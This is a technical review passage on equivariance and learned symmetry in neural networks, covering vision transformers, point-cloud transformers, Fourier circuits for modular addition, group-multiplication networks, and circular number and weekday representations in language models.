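The layer-by-layer analysis explains why convolution helps so little. Much of the error in all these networks comes from aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. Suppose a pattern has nine waves across a picture and the grid has only ten samples. The samples look like a single wave, and when the picture moves right by 1% of its width, this false wave moves left by 9%. Wheels on film seem to turn backwards for the same reason. In convolutional networks, aliasing arises when a layer produces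 a coarser grid or a nonlinear function such as ReLU creates sharp new detail. In vision transformers, the step from pixels to patches contributes the most, and the rest is spread fairly evenly over normalisation, MLPs and attention.

Larger networks, more training data and better training methods all reduced the error, often by more than other researchers' anti-aliasing filter did. Gruver and colleagues also took a transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images and trained it further on rotated digits. It misclassified 1.14% of them, half the error that Cohen and Welling had reported for group convolution, while the best network with built-in symmetry reached 0.68%. The transformer had the advantage of large-scale pretraining, so the comparison shows that data can make up for a lack of built-in symmetry, but not that the two are equally efficient.

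Learned equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images. The gaps were similar for transformers and convolutional networks. Exact weight tying for a transformation avoids these gaps because the resulting equivariance doesn't depend on the data.

These results are for classifiers from 2022. More recently, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of upright and rotated images in four vision encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Qwen2.5-VL. Similarity fell as the angle of rotation grew in all four, most steeply in DINOv2. The features are therefore not invariant, but they could still be equivariant, since features that change predictably with the angle would also become less similar. There is still no standard way to tell whether they are, and *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) proposes yet another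 approach, based on information theory.

### Learned symmetry in point clouds

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) investigates how a transformer might learn a symmetry, using point clouds, which are much simpler than images. A point cloud is a set of points on the surface of an object, and each token starts as the three coordinates of one point. Each transformer had only two blocks, one attention head per block and about 51,000 parameters. There was no positional encoding, because the coordinates already specify where each point is.

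The networks learned to classify objects from a limited number of transformed copies of each training example. One dataset, ModelNet10, contains ten kinds of object. The other contains five shapes, such as a sphere, a torus and two linked tori, which differ in their holes and connections. Stretching a torus doesn't remove its hole, so its class stays the same even when it is severely distorted. To measure invariance, the researchers compared the class probabilities for each object with those for its transformed copies.

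Transformations that preserve angles were easier to learn than those that don't, such as shearing or stretching along one axis. Among those that do, single types (translation, rotation or scaling) were easier than combinations, most clearly on ModelNet10. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest three reasons why combinations are harder, even though a network that is invariant to translation and to rotation is in principle also invariant to both together. The same number of examples has to cover more dimensions (six for translation with rotation instead of three for either alone), the mechanisms for different symmetries have to share the same weights, and small errors can add up.

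The networks also generalised beyond the transformations in their training data. After training on rotations of up to 90 degrees, they remained largely invariant between 90 and 180 degrees. They nearly matched PointNet, which has special components that bring objects into a standard position. Translation was one of the easiest transformations within the training range but the hardest outside it.

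#### Rotation

Rotating a point cloud multiplies every point by the same matrix R. The dot product of two points stays the same, because RRᵀ is the identity:

(xᵢR)(xⱼR)ᵀ = xᵢRRᵀxⱼᵀ = xᵢxⱼᵀ

If the matrix B in the attention score is a multiple of the identity, the scores are multiples of these dot products, so no rotation or reflection can change them. But B doesn't have to be that simple. Softmax gives the same result for scores of 2, 1 and 0 as for 5, 4 and 3, because only the differences between the scores matter. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that the attention weights stay the same under R exactly when

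xᵢ (RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ)ᵀ = 0

for all points i, j and k. This condition depends on the points as well as on B. A matrix that isn't symmetric under rotation can therefore still produce stable attention on the objects the network encounters.

The attention weights of the trained networks hardly changed when new objects were rotated. This fits the lemma, but the experiment tested activations rather than B itself. Stable attention is also only part of the explanation, because the values that attention averages still rotate with the object, so later parts of the network have to remove this effect before the final answer.

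#### Translation and scale

Translation adds the same vector t to every point, and the simplest remedy is to subtract one point from all the others. Points at 2, 5 and 9 on a line become 0, 3 and 7 after subtracting the first. If all three move by 10, subtracting the first again gives 0, 3 and 7. More generally, a network can subtract any weighted average whose weights aᵢⱼ sum to one and don't change with the shift:

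(xᵢ + t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ + t) = xᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

The trained networks seem to do this in their first block. In the researchers' examples, all tokens attend to a single point, often the same one after a shift. The attention output points roughly opposite to the residual stream, so adding it amounts to a subtraction. This requires the residual connection, which supplies the xᵢ that the network subtracts from. Small models made only of attention and normalisation learned to be both invariant and accurate only when they had residual connections.

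The shift must not change which point the head chooses. A head whose queries all equal one vector c would meet this condition. It gives point j the score c·(xⱼ + t) = c·xⱼ + c·t, and the second term is the same for every point, so it cancels in the softmax. With large enough scores, such a head always picks the point furthest in the direction c. The attention weights alone don't show whether the trained networks choose their points this way.

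Normalisation removes most of the effect of scale. Before each attention layer, the network subtracts each token's average and divides by its standard deviation, which removes almost any factor common to the token's values. However, the residual stream bypasses this step and still carries the object's size. In the second block, the attention output is much longer than the residual vector, so the remaining effect of size is relatively small. The first block did not show this pattern.

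#### Symmetric behaviour from asymmetric weights

Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the direction perpendicular to an object's surface at each point, a task in which the output must rotate with the object. If attention is invariant and the values rotate with the input, the output rotates too. The attention weights were again nearly unchanged when the object was rotated. The values would rotate correctly for every possible input and every rotation of the layer's vectors only if the matrix W_V were a multiple of the identity, and after training it was not. Still, the dot products between the values hardly changed on test objects. They conclude that the symmetry probably holds only approximately, for the kind of data the network has learned.

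That is plausible, but symmetry under three-dimensional rotation doesn't require a matrix to be a multiple of the identity. The networks use vectors of 64 numbers, which could represent 21 arrows in three-dimensional space and one number that doesn't rotate. A matrix that replaces the first arrow with twice the second minus the third commutes with every rotation, yet looks nothing like the identity. The result therefore rules out only the simplest form of weight symmetry. To look for other forms, a researcher would first have to know how rotating the object changes the 64 numbers.

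#### From points to patches

These mechanisms don't transfer directly to pictures, because an image token contains colours instead of coordinates. Adding the same vector to every patch changes the picture's brightness or tint, and multiplying every patch by the same number changes the contrast. A vision transformer that used the mechanisms for translation and scale would therefore learn to ignore lighting, but moving or enlarging an object would still change its patches in complicated ways.

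Rotation carries over a little better. A quarter turn moves each patch to a new place and reorders its pixels, and reordering preserves dot products just as R does. Without positional encodings, the lemma applies with the reordering matrix in place of R. A 45-degree turn mixes pixels from neighbouring patches, so no such matrix exists.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tried several positional encodings, as well as two and four attention heads, and found much the same behaviour. But they calculated the encodings from coordinates already in the tokens, whereas the pixels of an image patch don't include its position. They leave images to future work, along with experiments that would change the attention in a trained network to test whether the invariance depends on it.

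### Curve detectors in an image transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives direct evidence of a rotated family in a trained vision transformer. It found curve detectors in the second layer and measured how each one responds as a curve turns. Each detector consistently responded to one angle, and together they covered all angles, as in InceptionV1. The paper calls this a form of rotational equivariance.

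It also found position detectors. In early layers these respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole image. A feature for the third row and one for the fourth resemble translated copies of each other. Convolution makes such copies unnecessary, but a transformer has to represent position explicitly.

The tuning curves show that the features behave like a family, but not that the weights between families repeat, and it was this repetition that shortened the description of InceptionV1's circuits. Researchers could check the first step of a vision transformer as they did InceptionV1, because its patch filters are ordinary kernels that can be displayed and rotated. Individual filters might not match, though, because the residual stream can store each feature in a family as a mixture of coordinates.

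After that step, the nearest thing to a kernel has two parts. Suppose feature a adds the direction d_a to the residual stream at one token, and feature b reads another token along the direction e_b. If a head's attention depended only on the offset u between the tokens, the total weight from a to b would be

K(a → b; u) = Σ_h A_h(u) · w_h(a → b), with w_h(a → b) = d_a W_V W_O e_bᵀ

Here A_h(u) is the attention of head h at offset u, and W_V and W_O are that head's value and output matrices. Each head combines one spatial pattern with one table of weights between features, so a curve detector that needs horizontal lines at the top of an arc and sloping lines further right would require at least two heads, or attention that depends on the image.

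The rotation rule would then apply to the sum over heads, so a single head need not be symmetric. One head might attend upwards and another to the right, and a quarter turn would swap them. Real attention also changes with the image, so there is no fixed grid of weights to rotate and compare. Published studies that make this comparison in a trained image transformer are hard to find. Symmetric behaviour is well documented in these networks, and at least one has a rotated family of features, but no one has demonstrated a weight symmetry that shortens a circuit's description.

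### What tied weights would look like

Networks with built-in symmetry show what researchers would have to look for. Fu and colleagues make a vision transformer equivariant to quarter turns by first applying each patch filter in four orientations. Every token then has four blocks of numbers, one for each orientation. To compute the queries, the network uses four learned matrices, W₀ to W₃, in a repeating arrangement:

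| Query block | From 0° | From 90° | From 180° | From 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | W₀ | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ |
| 90° | W₃ | W₀ | W₁ | W₂ |
| 180° | W₂ | W₃ | W₀ | W₁ |
| 270° | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | W₀ |

The keys and values are arranged the same way, with their own matrices. These matrices have no spatial extent, so only their places in the table change. Group convolution ties its kernels in the same pattern, but it must also rotate them.

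Rotating the image by a quarter turn moves every block of a query and a key one place along. Their dot product adds up the same four terms in a different order, so the attention score doesn't change. This is the principle behind rotation invariance in point clouds, except that here it holds for any weights. Zaheer, Moon and Park (2026) confirmed this in *REViT-v2* on untrained networks with random weights, which had only tiny equivariance errors. Their design computes queries, keys and values with small group convolutions and needs no positional encoding.

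The position vectors in Fu and colleagues' design must be symmetric too. Patches that trade places under quarter turns, such as the four corners, share one vector, so a 14×14 grid has 49 different vectors instead of 196. If the patches don't overlap and these vectors are the only information about position, the network can't distinguish the corners. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, use a more flexible rule, in which the vector transforms along with the position. One corner can then have blocks (a, b, c, d) and the next (d, a, b, c), so the corners remain distinguishable.

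Weight tying made some of these networks smaller and more accurate. Fu and colleagues' reflection-equivariant version of ViT-B has 38 million parameters instead of 87 million, and it scored 80.28% on ImageNet instead of 77.18%. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since the ordinary ViT-S reached 78.23% with only 22 million parameters. The smallest model improved by just 0.3 percentage points. In Ông and Bökman's tests on aerial photographs, with networks of at most half a million parameters, equivariance clearly helped with 10% of the training data but made almost no difference with all of it.

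*Quick ViTs* (2025) tested whether an equivariant transformer would learn part of its symmetry if that part weren't built in. It replaced the transformer's symmetric patch filters with unrestricted ones and kept the rest of the architecture. The modified network could have learned symmetric filters, but it was less accurate than the original. This suggests that training doesn't fully replace the constraint, though accuracy alone doesn't show how symmetric the learned filters were.

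Ông and Bökman also prove that if an attention layer with one head is exactly equivariant, some set of equivariant query, key and value maps computes the same function. Such a layer therefore has a shorter description, even if its trained weights aren't in that form. The theorem doesn't cover layers that have several heads or are only approximately equivariant, and both are true of the layers in trained vision transformers.

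A researcher could still test a trained network for this structure. The first step would be to fit a matrix M that predicts how a quarter turn of the image changes the residual stream, as Erdogan and Lucic did for small autoencoders. The second would be to check whether the attention weights respect it:

MBMᵀ ≈ B

In a head-by-head comparison, B would be one head's product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and its rotated version might match a different head. With a residual stream of 768 numbers, B has 589,824 entries. If M shifts four blocks of 192 numbers in a cycle, exact symmetry leaves a quarter of B's entries free, or 147,456. These free entries would still need an explanation, like the one the tangent rule gave for curves.

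## Transformers trained on exactly symmetric tasks

Photographs are only roughly symmetric, and nobody knows in advance how a vision transformer's residual stream should change when an image rotates. Modular addition avoids the first problem and much of the second. In addition modulo 113, totals wrap around to zero at 113, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under this addition, and the task is exactly symmetric because adding s to the first number and t to the second always adds s + t to the answer.

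In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. The input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the network gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers c. Their main network has one attention layer with four heads, an MLP with 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 follows 4 or that 112 is next to 0.

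The training set was a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues link it to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In their account, the network gradually builds a general circuit that needs smaller weights than memorisation, and then loses the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not generalise.

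### Adding by rotating

The general circuit places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in order. With k = 14, adding 1 to a moves the point 14/113 of the way around the circle.

Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The attention and MLP layers do this with the standard identities

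cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The main network adds up the cosines of five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five were weighted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6. The gap is wider because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

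Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights as well as the activations. They tested the account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The MLP's output affects the scores through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same score.

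### From 1.4 million scores to ten numbers

A full table of scores has 113³ = 1,442,897 entries, one for each combination of a, b and c. If the score depends only on a + b − c modulo 113, then 113 numbers determine the whole table. The symmetry has 113 × 113 = 12,769 transformations, one for each choice of s and t. Dividing 1,442,897 by 12,769 gives 113, so the table shrinks by the largest factor that a symmetry with this many transformations allows.

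The five cosines take even fewer numbers to describe. Any list of 113 values is the sum of a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines, but the network's scores come mostly from five of the cosines, which can be described with ten numbers, five frequencies and five strengths. Symmetry doesn't require this second reduction, since a table with all 56 cosines would be just as symmetric.

| Assumption about the scores | Numbers needed |
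|---|---|
| None | 1,442,897 |
| They depend only on a + b − c | 113 |
| They are a sum of five cosines of a + b − c | 10 |

When Nanda and colleagues fitted the five strengths, the formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5% seems to be imperfection in the network rather than a part of its method that the researchers overlooked.

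In InceptionV1, the repeated weights became visible once researchers arranged curve detectors by orientation and compared them by relative angle. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, does the same job here. Its advantage is that shifting the numbers never mixes waves of different frequencies:

cos(w(a + s)) = cos(ws)·cos(wa) − sin(ws)·sin(wa)

A shift only rotates each cosine and sine pair in its own plane, just as rotating the image does to the waves that describe InceptionV1's curve features. A single coordinate of the embedding can contain several frequencies, which the Fourier transform separates.

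The ten numbers describe an idealised table of scores, not the network's roughly 226,000 weights. The combined weights from the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 scores, for example, form a table of 57,856 numbers. The ten wave directions reproduce this table with an error below 0.55% of its size, but we still need to specify how strongly each neuron contributes to each direction. That takes 10 × 512 = 5,120 numbers, about one-eleventh as many as in the full table.

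The neurons don't form a complete family of copies either. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the waves of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Of these neurons, 44 are tuned to frequency 14. Because 113 is prime, a neuron tuned to frequency 14 has 113 different shifted versions, so 44 neurons can't include them all. As in the toy layer that stored three curves in two neurons, the symmetry belongs to combinations of neurons. The functions cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the combinations that feed the scores.

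### Other circuits for the same task

The same symmetric task can have more than one solution. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises work that named the algorithm above the "clock" and found an alternative, the "pizza", which sometimes runs in parallel with it. The pizza algorithm in effect averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies in the direction halfway between the points, but its distance from the centre is scaled by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it shrinks as the points move apart. When the points for a and b are almost opposite each other, that frequency contributes hardly anything, and the network has to rely on other frequencies.

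That factor makes the scores depend on a − b as well as on a + b − c. Only shifting a and b by the same amount leaves a − b unchanged, so the symmetry has 113 transformations instead of 12,769 and reduces the table only to 12,769 numbers. The formula for the scores is still short, so more of the compression in this case comes from the formula than from symmetry.

The number of frequencies varies too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the transformers in the 2023 study used between three and eight, whereas MLPs with one hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. For 113 numbers, that is all 56 possible frequencies, which would leave only the saving from symmetry. The same paper notes that changing the training settings can change the circuit. A count of ten numbers therefore describes one trained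 network rather than modular addition in general.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that one-layer transformers also learned to add more than two numbers, up to five. In a network trained to add four numbers modulo 31, the attention weights had the shape of a two-dimensional cosine wave. So a regular pattern appears in attention, the part of a transformer that has no counterpart in a convolutional network.

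Analyzing a network with the wrong group can hide a symmetry, as happened with multiplication. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to their use of the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition but not multiplication.

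Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Because 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7.) So multiplying numbers means adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. With a transform that orders the numbers by exponent, describing the embedding of a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 took only a few frequencies, and the network's neurons grouped cleanly by frequency. The other transform did not give a short description of the same network.

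### Representations

In other groups, the order of combination matters. The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing rearrangement a after b usually gives a different result from doing b after a. A network trained on S₅ receives a and b and must output the combined rearrangement ab.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups, based on representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements:

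ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

An irreducible representation is one that no change of coordinates can split into smaller representations. Addition modulo 113 has a trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element, and one made of 2×2 rotation matrices for each frequency.

Each rearrangement in S₅ can be written as a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which is irreducible. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns 1 to a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

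In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of a 5×5 rearrangement matrix is the number of objects that stay in place. If c is correct, abc⁻¹ moves nothing and the trace is 5. Any other rearrangement leaves at most three objects in place. Every trace in the standard representation is one lower, so the correct answer scores 4 and the others at most 2. For a rotation matrix, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which makes the method for modular addition a special case.

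The detailed evidence comes from a fully connected network with 128 hidden neurons, not a transformer. The traces of two representations, sign and standard, together explained 84.8% of the variance in its 120³ = 1,728,000 scores. The weights for both inputs consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

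Chughtai and colleagues then applied summary versions of these measurements to fully connected networks and one-layer transformers trained on seven groups, with four runs for each combination of architecture and group. In both kinds of network, a few representations explained nearly all of the embedding weights, but different runs used different ones. The transformers consistently used fewer representations than the fully connected networks, although they had more parameters. After analysing one network, a researcher can therefore expect to find representations in the next, but can't predict which ones.

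### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same fully connected architecture on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup. Its cosets are shifted copies of this set. They come in two kinds, each of which sorts all 120 rearrangements into five equal classes. A coset of the first kind contains the rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to a given place, and a coset of the second kind contains those that move the object in a given place to place 1.

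Suppose a neuron helps to determine whether ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5. Rearrangement b acts first and moves the object from place 1 to some place m. Rearrangement a then moves whatever is in some place n to place 5, so the object ends up there exactly when m = n. The neuron can detect this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracting the number for m from the number for n. The result is zero only if the places match.

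The ReLU discards negative totals, so a second neuron with all its signs reversed handles those. When either neuron is active, the output weights favour answers that do not move place 1 to place 5. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together they identify the correct rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues found this kind of structure in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆. For over 99% of the neurons, knowing an input's coset reduced the uncertainty about the value the neuron received from that input, usually to almost nothing. When they removed the remaining neurons from the S₅ networks, 126 of the 128 kept their accuracy. The researchers found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

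Both accounts predict nearly the same scores, so the scores can't settle this dispute. If a network counts the places where ab and c agree, its count equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the trace of the 5×5 matrix. Stander and colleagues therefore argue that the match between scores and traces is a by-product of counting cosets.

They also tested their account by changing the networks. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, for example, improved the loss, as one would expect if pairs of neurons served to detect nonzero totals. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the experiments on networks trained on addition modulo 53 and saw changes in the same directions. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero. A coset algorithm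 is impossible there, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a network uses a coset algorithm.

### Five vectors that trade places

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The matrices of the standard representation act on a four-dimensional space, which contains five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. Every matrix in the representation only makes these vectors trade places. The circuit they found computes

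score(c) = −Σ (p·ρ(c)q) · ReLU(p·ρ(a)v − v·ρ(b)q)

Here p and q each run over the five vectors, and v is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. Each pair (p, q) has its own neuron, or several that together act as one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons.

The neuron's response to a depends on p·ρ(a)v. This takes at most five values as a varies, because multiplying p by ρ(a) can only give one of the five vectors. The response is therefore constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. It is also built from the entries of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Both accounts described the individual neurons correctly but didn't fully explain how the neurons combine. The representation account didn't explain the multiplication inside the ReLU, and the coset account didn't specify which of many possible values the weights should take.

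The new account also explains why networks in the 2023 experiments learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than its other four-dimensional irreducible representation. The smallest set of vectors that the group permutes has five members in the standard representation and ten in the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

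These 25 neurons are a feature family in the same sense as InceptionV1's curve detectors. Multiplying a by an element of the group permutes the vectors p, and multiplying b permutes the vectors q, so each neuron takes over the role of another. The architecture doesn't require this, because the network has separate, unrestricted weights for every element of the group. Such a family is possible for S₅ because the group has a set of only five vectors to permute, whereas addition modulo 113 would need too many neurons.

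### Explanations that prove something

The accounts of S₅ all sounded plausible, and each had experimental support. To compare them, Wu and colleagues converted the explanations into proofs about accuracy, a method they took from a study of networks that find the largest of four numbers. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements and count the correct answers, which is exact but doesn't use any explanation. A researcher who understands the network should be able to write a shorter proof.

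Their proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network's correct answer beats its best wrong answer.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

For example, if the margin is 3 and the possible difference is 2 for 90% of the pairs and 4 for the rest, the proof guarantees at least 90% accuracy. The true accuracy may be higher.

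Symmetry shortens the second step. In the idealised network, changing a or b by an element of the group only rearranges the scores, so the margin is the same for every pair and one run of the network is enough. The third step uses general inequalities about the weights instead of checking every combination. With m hidden neurons and a group of size |G|, the total work grows as m|G|² instead of m|G|³.

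A proof of this kind tests whether an explanation is both short and accurate. Restating all the weights would give a tight bound but save no time, while a short explanation that omits something important gives a large difference in the third step and makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. The bound also holds for every input, however the small errors combine, unlike a count of unexplained weights or the accuracy of a pruned circuit.

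Wu and colleagues trained 100 fully connected networks on S₅. The proof based on the five vectors took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but 0% for many others, so the average guarantee was 50.4%. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network.

A guarantee of zero can result from a faulty explanation or from a clumsy proof. In 45 of the 100 networks, inspection showed that the explanation did not fully hold, because either the neurons did not share one vector v or some of the pairs (p, q) were missing. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%. However, Wu and colleagues concede that their version of the coset proof may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. A low guarantee is therefore only a reason to look for what is missing, although a high one is strong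 evidence for an explanation.

The reported times also exclude the time spent finding the explanation. Before the proof begins, a program labels each neuron and groups the vectors. The researchers ran it several times for each network and kept the result with the best bound. The explanation fits other groups less well: it failed to describe 48% of the networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of even rearrangements of five objects, mostly because pairs were missing. All these networks had a single hidden layer and no attention, so a comparable proof for the transformers would also have to bound the errors in their attention weights.

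## Repeated structure in language models

In 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, asked what equivariance would look like in natural language, and whether it is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or specific to vision. Text has no obvious counterpart to rotating a photograph, which leaves its curves as curves. Reversing the order of the words in a sentence, for example, usually produces nonsense.

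Some changes to a text have regular effects. Adding a paragraph at the start moves every later word by the same number of positions. In a question about dates, changing the starting day from Monday to Tuesday moves the answer one day forward. Adding one to a number in a sum adds one to the total. "King" relates to "queen" much as "man" relates to "woman". Translating a sentence into French changes nearly every word but keeps most of the meaning.

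Some of these examples are more useful than others. A transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so much of its symmetry under shifts in position comes from the architecture. Translation between languages doesn't form a neat group, because a word can have several counterparts in another language or none. Most of the evidence concerns days, months and numbers, which are easier to study because researchers know in advance what the transformation should do.

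### Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction in the residual stream. They grouped similar directions from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then checked whether each group's activations could be split into simpler features, either independent ones, as latitude and longitude might be, or alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. In three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, respectively, lay in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for how hard they were to split.

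The researchers then asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", using every weekday with durations of one to seven days and every month with durations of one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekday questions correct, out of 49 | Month questions correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions, so a circle in the activations doesn't imply a circuit that calculates with it. Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use their circles by changing the activations at the word for the day or month. They moved the point on the circle to a different day or month and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as effectively as replacing all the activations at that word, so the later layers do get the day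 or month from the circle.

This is evidence of symmetry in the activations, but the experiment didn't test the weights. The 49 weekday questions have seven possible answers each, for a total of 343 scores. In a fully symmetric circuit, each score would depend only on the starting day plus the duration minus the answer, modulo 7, so seven numbers would determine all 343. Every question would then be a shifted copy of every other, and a model would get either all 49 right or all 49 wrong. Mistral's 31 correct answers rule out exact symmetry, though Llama's 143 correct answers about months are consistent with approximate symmetry.

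The weekday circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B the words "very early" before "on Monday" moved the activations towards Sunday, and "very late" moved them towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy". Moving the activations along the circle towards the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure.

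The researchers also moved the activations around the whole circle at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states. Part of this pattern came from the scores for the weekday words, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those words.

Seven separate states can still have a cyclic symmetry, because a step of one day doesn't require a state between Monday and Tuesday. The result undermines the further simplification a continuous feature manifold would offer, because a formula for every angle on the circle would mostly describe activations the model doesn't produce. The days are also unevenly spaced; equal spacing would put them 51.4 degrees apart.

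### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary numbers don't wrap around, but language models represent them partly with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums correctly. They described the activations for a number a as a combination of nine terms:

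a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a line and each pair is a circle. A line and one circle make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix. Adding s to a moves the point by s along the line and by 360·s/T degrees around each circle. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point because they have the same last digit. The symmetry therefore comes partly from decimal notation as well as from addition.

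To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the nine-term helix fit for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. A general-purpose fit with the same number of directions reached 6.13, and a fit made of powers of the number reached 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. The helix did less well than the general-purpose fit on some other tasks, including integer division, so GPT-J probably represents more about numbers than the helix captures.

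This describes the activations with about one-eleventh as many entries. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries each, so the vectors for 100 numbers take 409,600, while nine directions take 36,864. Symmetry under shifts alone would allow many more circles, so most of the reduction comes from the small number of periods, as it did in the small transformers trained on modular addition.

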